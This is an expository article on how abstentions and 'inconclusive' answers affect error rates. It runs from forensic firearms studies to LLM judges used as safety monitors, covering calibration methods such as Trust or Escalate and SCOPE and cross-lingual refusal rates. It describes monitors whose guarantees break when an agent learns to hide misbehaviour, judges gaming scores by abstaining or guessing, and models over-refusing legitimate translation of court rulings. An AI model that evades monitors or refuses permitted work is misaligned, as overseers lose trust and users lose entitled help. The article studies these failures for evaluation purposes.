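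Biedermann (2026) argues in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?* that an error is a mismatch between a statement and the truth, and that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has made no statement about which gun fired the bullet. Calling that report an error therefore assumes that the examiner should have given a different answer, which is a value judgement.

Critics reply that examiners can avoid errors by declining to answer. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive result is a mistake if the evidence was good enough for a conclusion, and proposed that a panel of experts or the consensus of other examiners should decide whether it was. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports the objection that the consensus can be wrong, and that a correct elimination would count as an error if the panel thought the evidence too weak.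 *A call for open science in forensics* (2024) criticises the Ames study because each examiner decides how much evidence is enough, and that personal threshold directly changes the measured accuracy. CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, calls error rates misleadingly low when they include inconclusive results only in the denominator.

Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers report success rates beside error rates. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, accused a study of handwriting experts of counting inconclusive results as correct. The experts had made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%, and he calculated 3.6% after removing the inconclusive ones. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted such results as neither errors nor correct. When examiners have "inconclusive"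 as a third option, a low error rate no longer implies a high success rate. In Guyll and colleagues' study of 1,811 cartridge-case comparisons, including inconclusive results in the total lowered the false-positive rate only from 0.9% to 0.6%, but it lowered the share of different-gun pairs that examiners correctly eliminated from 99.1% to 63.5%.

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) proposes a compromise. If every examiner finds the same bullet inconclusive, the bullet is probably the reason. If some examiners almost always answer "inconclusive" and others almost never do on similar bullets, the reason is more likely the examiners. Luby and Kadane therefore calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and between items, and count the examiners' share of the total variance as failures.

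For the bullets from different guns, Luby and Kadane looked separately at examiners who had made at least one elimination based on the fine marks left by an individual gun. This group's error rate was 0.8% when inconclusive results were included in the denominator but not counted as errors, and 58% when they were all counted as errors. Luby and Kadane attributed 74% of the variance to the examiners, which gives a "failure rate" of 43%. This rises to 51% under a model that accounts for which bullets each examiner saw. In a fingerprint study, they attributed only 15.5% of the variance on different-source pairs to the examiners. Biedermann welcomes the analysis but worries that it reintroduces the idea that an "inconclusive" can be an error.

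Excluding inconclusive results can make the error rate very misleading, as it does for the remaining examiners. They made no eliminations of that kind, so their only definite answers on different-gun bullets were mistakes. Their error rate is 100% if inconclusive results are excluded and 0.4% if they are counted in the denominator.

Luby and Kadane's idea is fairly easy to apply to AI judges because an evaluator can give every judge the same items, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their COVID-19 passages.

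The forensic dispute may be hard to settle because courts have no agreed default rule. An inconclusive result fails to link a suspect's gun to the crime, so it could count as an elimination. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) considers that option among others. But Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may present such results as evidence of guilt. In Guyll and colleagues' study, an inconclusive result was instead evidence against a match, since examiners gave one on 35.9% of different-gun pairs and only 6.5% of same-gun pairs. An AI team is in a better position than the courts because it can read its default rule in its own code.

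### Kappa and the cost of a third label

So far, only the judge has failed to give a verdict. When human annotators can also answer CANNOT_ASSESS, the evaluator has a table with three labels on each side. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a made-up one:

| Human label | Judge: MET | Judge: UNMET | Judge: CANNOT_ASSESS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| UNMET | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
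| CANNOT_ASSESS | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

They measure agreement with accuracy and with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which the human and the judge agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportions. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

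Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With all three labels, the human and the judge agree on 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 items, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.60. Chance agreement is $0.45^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.365$, so kappa is 0.235/0.635, or 0.370.

| Treatment of CANNOT_ASSESS | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the item if either side abstained | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
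| Recode as UNMET | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Excluding abstentions looks best because it removes the 20 items on which only one side abstained. Keeping abstention as a third class counts all 20 as disagreements, but also counts the 10 items on which both sides abstained as agreements. Recoding abstentions as MET instead of UNMET would leave accuracy at 0.700 but lower kappa to 0.341.

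Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That is harmless with two labels, because there is only one kind of disagreement. With three, a judge that says UNMET when the human says MET loses as much as a judge that says CANNOT_ASSESS, which few evaluators would intend. Weighted kappa lets the evaluator set a cost $w_{ij}$ for each combination of human label $i$ and judge label $j$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{i\cdot}\,p_{\cdot j}}$$

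Here $p_{ij}$ is the observed share of items with that combination, and $p_{i\cdot}\,p_{\cdot j}$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement has a weight of 0. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the formula reduces to ordinary kappa.

The penalty for abstaining can change which judge scores higher. Suppose people have labelled 50 items MET and 50 UNMET. Judge P answers everything and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, evenly split between the two labels. Judge Q gets 70 right and abstains on 30, also evenly split. If an abstention carries the same penalty as a wrong label, P scores higher, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.54. If it carries half the penalty, Q scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.60. On Rao and Callison-Burch's own table the same change hardly matters (0.370 becomes 0.368), but an evaluator cannot know that without trying it. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to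 state the penalties they use, since software will otherwise apply its own.

### When is it worth abstaining?

Kappa measures agreement, and the costs in it are relative. A team that deploys a judge can instead put a price on each outcome directly. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss, $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_a$ the cost of an abstention, such as the price of a human review. Let $p$ be the probability that a transcript is harmful, given everything the judge can see. The expected cost is then

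- $p\,c_m$ if the judge clears the transcript,
- $(1-p)\,c_f$ if it flags the transcript,
- $c_a$ if it abstains.

Abstaining is cheapest when $c_a$ is below both of the other costs, which happens when

$$\frac{c_a}{c_m} < p < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_f}$$

Suppose the penalty is $c_m = 100$ for a miss, $c_f = 10$ for a false alarm and $c_a = 5$ for a review. The judge should clear transcripts with less than a 5% chance of being harmful, flag those above 50%, and send the rest to a person. The range sent to review shrinks as $c_a$ rises and disappears when $c_a$ reaches $c_m c_f/(c_m+c_f)$, about 9.1 here, above which the judge should always answer.

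If a miss and a false alarm both carry a penalty of 1, the condition simplifies to abstaining when the more likely label has a chance of being wrong greater than $c_a$. C. K. Chow published this rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, and much of selective prediction derives from it. The firearms examiners' thresholds have the same structure. *How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) describes "inconclusive" as the range between two cut-offs on a similarity scale, with identifications above it and eliminations below. An examiner who fears false identifications more than unanswered cases will set the upper cut-off higher.

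The same prices can rank judges. Compare the running example's judge with a hypothetical rival that answers all 1,000 transcripts, misses 20 of the harmful ones and raises 54 false alarms. The rival's accuracy is 92.6%. The running judge beats it if non-verdicts are excluded (94.7%) or counted as flagged (93.0%), and loses if they count as cleared (91.0%) or wrong (89.0%). Costs show which comparison applies:

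| What happens to a transcript without a verdict | Cost of the running judge | Cost of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it for 5 | 1,340 | 2,540 |
| A person reviews it for 40 | 3,440 | 2,540 |
| The pipeline lets it pass | 5,040 | 2,540 |
| The pipeline blocks it | 1,240 | 2,540 |

The running judge's 6 misses and 44 false alarms cost 1,040, and the rest of its total cost comes from its 60 non-verdicts. If a human reviews those 60 transcripts and is always right, the running judge is the better choice as long as each review costs less than 25. If the transcripts pass without review, it costs twice as much as the rival.

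Blocking has a slightly lower expected loss than a review at 5 because a non-verdict from this judge is a sign of harm. Guyll and colleagues measure such signals with a *likelihood ratio*, the rate of a response in one group divided by its rate in the other. The judge gives no verdict on 40% of harmful transcripts and 2.2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 18. Before the judge runs, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 1 to 9. After a non-verdict they are 18 times higher, or 2 to 1. This is a 67% chance of harm, above the 50% point at which flagging becomes the option with the lowest expected loss.

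Refusals don't necessarily follow Chow's rule, because a provider's filter may block a transcript regardless of the judge's estimate of $p$. The evaluator can still price the outcomes as in the table, but she shouldn't assume that the judge has abstained where abstaining saves money.

### Scores that reward silence or guessing

Once people choose judges by their scores, a bad scoring rule can also change how judges behave, even if nobody cheats. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will drift towards whatever behaviour the rule rewards.

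Excluding non-verdicts from the accuracy figure rewards a judge for abstaining. The judge in the running example has a selective accuracy of 94.7%, so it can raise its score by declining any item on which its chance of being right is below 94.7%. Suppose it withholds another 200 verdicts, of which 160 would have been right. It is then correct on 730 of 740 answered items, or 98.6%, but is less useful. As its accuracy rises, so does the threshold below which declining an item raises its score. Guyll and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a technique identifies 1 of 100 matching pairs and calls the other 99 inconclusive, yet has perfect sensitivity when those 99 are excluded.

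Leaving inconclusive results in the denominator without counting them as errors does not solve this. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, describe a method that answers "inconclusive" every time. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both zero, like those of a method that is always right. Swofford and colleagues want researchers to publish the full table of true states and answers instead of two error rates. They also separate two questions that the word "error" conflates: how well a method tells matching from non-matching pairs, and whether the examiner followed the method's rules when choosing "inconclusive". An AI judge's abstention could likewise be appropriate or inappropriate under its instructions without being a wrong verdict.

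People may respond to these incentives too. Luby and Kadane conjecture that the examiners in such experiments probably understood that low false-positive rates would help their profession, and may have answered "inconclusive" more often than they would in real cases. They also discuss pressures in crime laboratories that could push examiners towards identifications.

Counting non-verdicts as wrong has the opposite flaw of encouraging the judge to always guess, since a guess has some chance of being right. If the judge in the running example flipped a coin for each of its 60 missing verdicts, it would get about 30 right and raise its accuracy from 89.0% to 92.0%, although the evaluator would have learned nothing about those transcripts. In Chow's terms, this rule penalizes an abstention as much as an error. Giving abstentions half credit removes the expected gain from flipping a coin, but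 any guess slightly better than chance still raises the expected score.

Scoring by the default rule is harder to game in this way, because an abstention gets the same score as the default label. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that it also hides the difference between a judge that abstains when unsure and one that commits to the default label. An evaluator who wants to know whether a judge abstains when it is likely to be wrong needs to count abstentions separately or plot accuracy against coverage.

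Some evidence suggests that training on right answers discourages abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions, many of which had no definite answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. The paper also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems made the model worse at abstaining. A reward that treats "I don't know" as no better than a mistake would have this effect, though the experiment did not isolate that cause. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were answering questions rather than judging other systems, but developers who train judges to match human labels could create the same incentive.

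## What does a risk-coverage curve show, and can a judge learn when to abstain?

A single accuracy figure describes a judge at one level of caution. If the judge attaches a confidence score to every verdict, the evaluator can choose that level by withholding verdicts that score below a threshold. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate at each threshold. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

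### Drawing the curve

The evaluator sorts the judge's verdicts on labelled items from most to least confident. She accepts only the top verdict, then the top two, and so on. At each step, she plots selective risk (the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong) against coverage.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, and the ones ranked fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong:

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
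|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% to 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 0.300 |

Selective risk is 0.20 at half coverage and 0.30 at full coverage. In between, it jumps at each error and falls slightly with each correct verdict. Stopping at half coverage would give fewer verdicts and a higher error rate than continuing to 70%. With thousands of items, most of these bumps disappear, but the left end of the curve is always based on only a few verdicts.

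If confidence were unrelated to correctness, selective risk would average 0.30 at every level of coverage. If the three errors had the three lowest confidence scores, selective risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. So the right-hand end of the curve depends only on the judge's accuracy, while the rest also depends on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

### The area under the curve

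Researchers often compare judges with one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it as the average of the selective risks at each step, which estimates the error rate at a coverage level picked at random. In the example, the ten risks add up to 1.28, so the area is 0.128. It would be 0.065 with the best possible ordering and about 0.30 with a random one.

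Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this measure puts too much weight on confident errors. An error at rank 1 raises the selective risk at all ten steps, and raises it most at the early steps, where the risk is averaged over few verdicts. The error adds 0.293 to the area, 29 times as much as an error at rank 10.

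As a result, a worse judge can get a better score. Suppose judge X makes two errors in ten verdicts, at confidence ranks 1 and 10, and judge Y makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 7. X is more accurate. It also orders its verdicts slightly better, since when each error is paired with each correct verdict, the error has the higher confidence in 50% of X's pairs and 52% of Y's. Yet Y scores better, because a lower area under the risk-coverage curve counts as better, and Y's area is 0.242 while X's is 0.303.

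Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors at each step by the total number of items instead of the number accepted. The result, which they call *generalized risk*, is the chance that an item gets a wrong verdict and the evaluator accepts it. Averaged over the ten steps, it is 0.11 for X and 0.17 for Y, which puts them in the right order. The judge in the first example scores 0.10. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores, the new measure substantially changed the ranking on five of six data sets.

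They also review several older fixes. One subtracts the area of the best possible ordering, which would leave 0.063 in the first example, but the result still depends on accuracy in ways its inventors did not intend. Another measures only how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so it ignores how many are wrong. A third, based on the F1 score, gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%.

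All of these measures help compare methods in general, but they average over coverage levels that a team may never use. A team that knows it can have people review a fifth of its transcripts would learn more from the selective risk at 80% coverage. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for this purpose.

### What the curve hides

A refusal has no confidence score, so the evaluator cannot place it in the ranking. Suppose she had sent the first judge twelve items and it refused two. Even if she accepts all ten verdicts, coverage stops at 10/12, or 83%. If she drops the refusals before sorting, the curve runs to 100% and looks the same as the curve of a judge that answered everything. If her software adds up the ten risks but divides by twelve, the refusals make the judge look better, because the area falls from 0.128 to 0.107.

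The curve can also improve while the judge gets worse at catching harm. In the running example, the judge gave 940 verdicts, 50 of them wrong. Suppose it is most confident about bland transcripts, including the 6 harmful ones it wrongly cleared. The evaluator raises the confidence threshold and withholds 140 verdicts: 30 correct flags, 30 false alarms and 80 correct clearances.

| Transcripts | Coverage before | Error rate before | Coverage after | Error rate after |
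|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.0% | 5.3% | 80.0% | 2.5% |
| Harmful | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Harmless | 97.8% | 5.0% | 85.6% | 1.8% |

The overall error rate has halved, but the judge now misses 20% of the harmful transcripts it answers, up from 10%. Its recall over all harmful transcripts has dropped from 54% to 24%. The overall curve barely reflects this because harmful transcripts make up only 30 of the 800 remaining verdicts.

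Separate curves for the two classes would reveal the problem. For harmful transcripts, the evaluator plots the miss rate against coverage, which is the share of those transcripts with an accepted verdict. For harmless transcripts, she plots the false-alarm rate against coverage of the harmless transcripts. She should mark the same thresholds on both curves, because one threshold can give very different coverage in each class, as it does here.

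Another option is to change the loss function, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends when one class is rare. *AUC-based Selective Classification* replaces the error rate with a measure of how well the system ranks one class above the other. That helps with imbalance, but a safety team still can't determine from a single number for both classes how many harmful items get through.

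Two judges with the same curve may also cover different items. If each accepts 80 of the same 100 transcripts and errs on 5% of those 80, they could have as few as 60 accepted transcripts in common. One might withhold verdicts on hacking and the other on medicine. If the evaluator passes each judge's abstentions to the other, the two could cover all 100 transcripts if their abstentions don't overlap, but only 80 if they abstain on the same ones.

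### Finding a usable confidence score

The best judges in the German clinical study never abstained, even though they were allowed to, so offering the option is not enough. The alternative is to compute a confidence score for each verdict and treat verdicts below a set threshold as abstentions. This only works if correct verdicts score higher than wrong ones.

Asking the judge how confident it is works poorly. Researchers usually test a confidence score with AUROC, the chance that a random correct verdict scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two chatbot replies and compared its choices with people's. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the probability it assigned to its chosen label. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested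 stated confidence with four open models on three benchmarks and found AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50.

A judge can also become more accurate without getting better at recognising its errors. Badshah and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B judge each pair of replies from MT-Bench five times and took the majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% for their own method. But when they used the size of the majority as a confidence score, its AUROC was 0.41. Larger majorities were, if anything, more likely to be wrong, so withholding the narrow votes would not have helped.

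Jung and colleagues' own score, *simulated annotators*, imitates a panel of human raters. They show the judge five examples of one person's past choices and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other people and average the five sets of probabilities. The label with the highest average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

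This raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC to 0.72 and cut the average gap between the judge's confidence and its rate of agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. But when Jung and colleagues replaced the people's choices with coin flips, the AUROC was still 0.71 and the gap 0.113. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge varied examples and averaging the results, rather than from imitating people.

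### Trust or Escalate: a threshold with a guarantee

Even with a good score, the evaluator has to decide where to set the threshold. She could pick the lowest one that gives at most 10% errors on her labelled data. But some thresholds will meet that limit by luck, and picking the lowest that does makes her more likely to choose one of them.

Jung and colleagues deal with this by requiring a margin. The evaluator chooses a target error rate $\alpha$ and a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$. For each threshold $\lambda$, she counts the $n$ accepted verdicts in a labelled calibration set and the $w$ that disagree with people, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate:

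$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le w)\ge\delta\}$$

This bound is the highest error rate that would still have at least a $\delta$ chance of producing as few errors as were observed. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and 100 accepted verdicts, 5 errors pass and 6 fail, even though 6% is well below the 10% target.

The evaluator begins with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops before the bound first exceeds $\alpha$. Because she tests the thresholds in a fixed order, she doesn't have to correct for the number she tries. This procedure guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets she might have drawn, the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the verdicts it gives.

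A verdict with confidence below the threshold goes to a stronger judge. In the experiments, the order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and the chain abstained only when all three lacked confidence. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the items that earlier judges sent on. Each also gets a third of the allowed failure chance $\delta$, so the total chance of failure is at most $\delta$. The chain's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

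Jung and colleagues tested the chain on pairs of summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration items and a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold with no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

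The safety margin reduced coverage by about two percentage points and nearly doubled the success rate. Most accepted verdicts (56.5%) came from the two cheaper judges. On chatbot replies with an 85% target, coverage was 63.2% and 91.0% of splits succeeded.

Coverage falls as the agreement target gets stricter. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), in the version submitted to a conference, reports coverage on the summaries of 96.0% for a target of 70% agreement, 77.9% for 80% and 28.9% for 95%.

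Whether the chain saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4, and coverage on the chatbot replies fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also looked at the items on which the judges abstained. An average of 81.5% of human raters sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the accepted items, so the judges tended to abstain where people disagreed. That is sensible when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. A monitor for harmful actions also needs to abstain when an expert would clearly know the answer but the judge doesn't, and this comparison cannot test whether judges do that.

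### SCOPE: a looser rule and higher coverage

SCOPE also chooses between two replies, but it derives confidence from a known weakness of judges, their tendency to favour whichever reply comes first. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the probability $\bar p$ that it prefers reply A. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average:

$$s = -[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)]$$

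If the judge gives A a 95% chance in both orders, $s$ is about 0.20. If it gives A 95% when A comes first and 35% when A comes second, the average is 65% and $s$ is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. A judge that is very confident in both orders but contradicts itself therefore gets a high uncertainty score.

The calibration rule works like a budget. Selective risk is awkward to control because the number of accepted items, its denominator, is itself random, a difficulty that *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also discusses. SCOPE avoids the fraction. Each correct accepted verdict subtracts $\alpha$ from a running total and each wrong one adds $1-\alpha$. For $m$ accepted calibration verdicts with $w$ errors, the total must satisfy

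$$w-\alpha m\le -1$$

SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that meets this condition. With a 10% target and 100 accepted verdicts, it allows 9 errors, while Trust or Escalate allows 5.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of human preferences, with 1,000 random splits each. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98.3% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected replies. Qwen2.5-32B needed to abstain on few pairs because its error rate without abstention was already 10.6% when it saw each pair in both orders.

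Coverage fell sharply on harder material. The two judges tested accepted 13.9% and 20.0% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares harmful and safe replies, and 2.3% and 11.4% of those in JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning, maths and coding problems. Safety teams should probably expect coverage closer to these figures than to 98%.

On MT-Bench, SCOPE covered 24.6% to 54.3% of pairs, while Badshah and colleagues' version of Trust or Escalate covered 17.1% to 22.6%. Part of the difference comes from the confidence score, since their version used a vote among five simulated annotators, which can take only three values. The guarantees also differ, because Trust or Escalate limits the error rate for at least 90% of calibration sets, whereas SCOPE limits the average error rate over all of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the weaker judge's error rate averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9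 points. Some of this spread is noise from small test samples, but a team that calibrates only once could easily end up above 10%.

SCOPE's proof has a gap as well. It assumes only that calibration items and new items are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. But the threshold is fitted using only the calibration items. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right by luck in about 28% of calibration sets ($0.88^{10}$). That is enough for SCOPE to accept some verdicts at a 10% target, and 12% of the new verdicts it then accepts will be wrong. Trust or Escalate, which lists its thresholds in advance, would accept any verdicts from this judge in at most 10% of calibration sets.

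The problem arises because SCOPE's running total can fall as well as rise when the threshold loosens. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee can "fail arbitrarily badly" in such cases. With enough data, the excess error is usually limited. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that for a related method it is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, where $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $n$ the number of calibration items. This fits SCOPE's experiments, where the error stayed below the target on average with 1,000 calibration items and informative scores.

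### Looking things up before abstaining

Both methods compare two replies, while a safety judge usually labels one output at a time. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (August 2026) describes all existing guarantees for judges as limited to pairs. That same month, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, who also developed SCOPE, published a method for single answers in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026). A judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the method accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise, it runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The judge abstains only if it is still unsure.

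At a 20% error target, the second step raised the coverage of the judge Qwen3-8B from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the search results, but a control run that used the second prompt without them reached 57%. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking again with a different prompt. The search results also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the data set.

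The guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches for the best pair on the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a version that corrects for the search:

| Questions | Error target | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |
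| Natural Questions | 20% | 82% | 5% |

The correction is far too strict because it treats every pair of thresholds as a separate risk of error, although neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. Badshah and colleagues think the coverage they could guarantee is much closer to the uncorrected figures. The average error rate in the uncorrected runs stayed below the target, but the high coverage figures come from this uncorrected version, which has no proof behind it.

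The guarantee is also relative to the labels used for calibration. Here, another model produced most of those labels by comparing each answer with a reference. When Badshah and colleagues instead required an exact match with the reference, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 56% to zero at a 15% target, because many correct answers that were worded differently counted as wrong.

The same experiments give the best evidence that a judge can learn when to abstain. Badshah and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen3-8B to predict whether its verdicts were correct, and used that prediction as the confidence score. At a 10% target, coverage on HotpotQA rose from 4% to 44%. At a 5% target, coverage on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known people and things, rose from 0% to 71%. A simpler predictor helped less and sometimes did worse than the untrained score. The experiments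 used only factual questions with known answers, and nobody has yet shown similar gains for judges of harmful behaviour.

### How far the guarantees reach

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a monitor. It fails if the tested system changes after calibration, if users make new kinds of requests, or if an agent learns to hide its misbehaviour. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the tested model or the judge requires recalibration.

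Mild changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their chain on replies from one group of chatbots and tested it on another. The chain met each target in at least 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below the targets. Neither test involved a system trying to fool the judge.

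When new items differ from the calibration items, statisticians often give more weight to the calibration items that most resemble the new ones. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that this fails on raw text because texts differ in too many irrelevant ways. It proposes summarising each item by the features that explain the judge's errors and matching on those instead. In its experiments, this kept score intervals closer to their stated reliability when the tested model or the topic changed.

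Even exchangeability would not be enough for a safety team, because these methods limit errors among accepted verdicts, not how many harmful transcripts the judge misses. With a 10% error target and a few hundred calibration items, a judge that calls everything safe would pass under either rule if only 5% of transcripts were harmful.

An evaluator could limit the miss rate by calibrating on harmful items alone, but she would need many labels. Even if the judge misses nothing, it takes 22 accepted harmful items to show with 90% confidence that its miss rate at a fixed threshold is below 10%, since $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.1. In the running example, she would have to label about 370 transcripts to get them. The limit would still apply only to harmful items that receive a verdict. Abstaining more can't raise recall over all harmful items unless the pipeline blocks the withheld items or sends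 them to someone who can catch the harm.

Some abstentions should not depend on confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies judges that receive evidence both for and against a claim. These judges often pick a side confidently even though their instructions allow them to withhold a verdict. A confidence threshold like Chow's rule cannot catch these cases, because the judge's confidence score is high. *Cherry-pick Override* proposes a separate controller that decides whether the evidence permits a verdict.

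A judge's refusals may not track its confidence, and SCOPE has no way to record them. It takes the probabilities that the judge's reply will begin with "A" or "B" and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a judge had a 98% chance of opening with a refusal, a 1.9% chance of "A" and a 0.1% chance of "B", SCOPE would record a 95% preference for A. If the judge is a commercial model behind a provider's filter, the evaluator may get no probabilities.

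She can still treat each refusal as an abstention. The limit on errors among accepted verdicts still holds if the same filter acts on the calibration items and the new ones. It no longer applies if she calibrates on harmless benchmark questions that never trigger the filter and then deploys the judge on transcripts that do, because the accepted verdicts then come from a different mix of items.

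## Do refusals differ by language, and what does that do to comparisons?

A team might validate a judge in English, then use it to compare how safely a chatbot behaves in English, Telugu and Swahili. The chatbot may refuse harmful requests more often in one language than in another, which is a real difference in behaviour. But the judge may also misclassify refusals in a language it handles poorly, or decline to give a verdict more often there. Either problem with the judge changes the measured harm rate, even if the chatbot behaves identically in all three languages.

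### Tested systems that refuse more in one language

To compare languages fairly, researchers give a system the same requests in each. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) does this for English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. The model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in countries where people speak these languages, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Google's software translated the requests into the relevant African language, and native speakers corrected the translations.

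The tested models refused harmful requests more often in English than in the African languages. A judge also scored ten models from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk in each request. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 98.8 in English and 96.7 in the African languages, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2.

Llama's score for writing quality fell even further, from 74.1 to 8.4. Models often failed to help with a harmful request only because the reply was incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and do not count it as safe behaviour. An evaluator who recorded such replies as refusals would wrongly credit the model with recognising that the requests were harmful. A later version that wrote better Wolof could turn out to be more harmful.

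*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* compares four European languages. Its researchers took 100 disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings, prepared each in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five open models to translate or summarise them. Three models almost never refused. The other two refused translations at rates that depended on the language they had to write in:

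| Language of the translation | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| French | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Italian | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| English | 5.4% | 4.4% |

Llama refused most often in French and GPT-OSS in Italian, so one model's pattern doesn't reliably predict another's. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the language of the output multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Chance also affected refusals, since the same request sent twice did not always get the same response.

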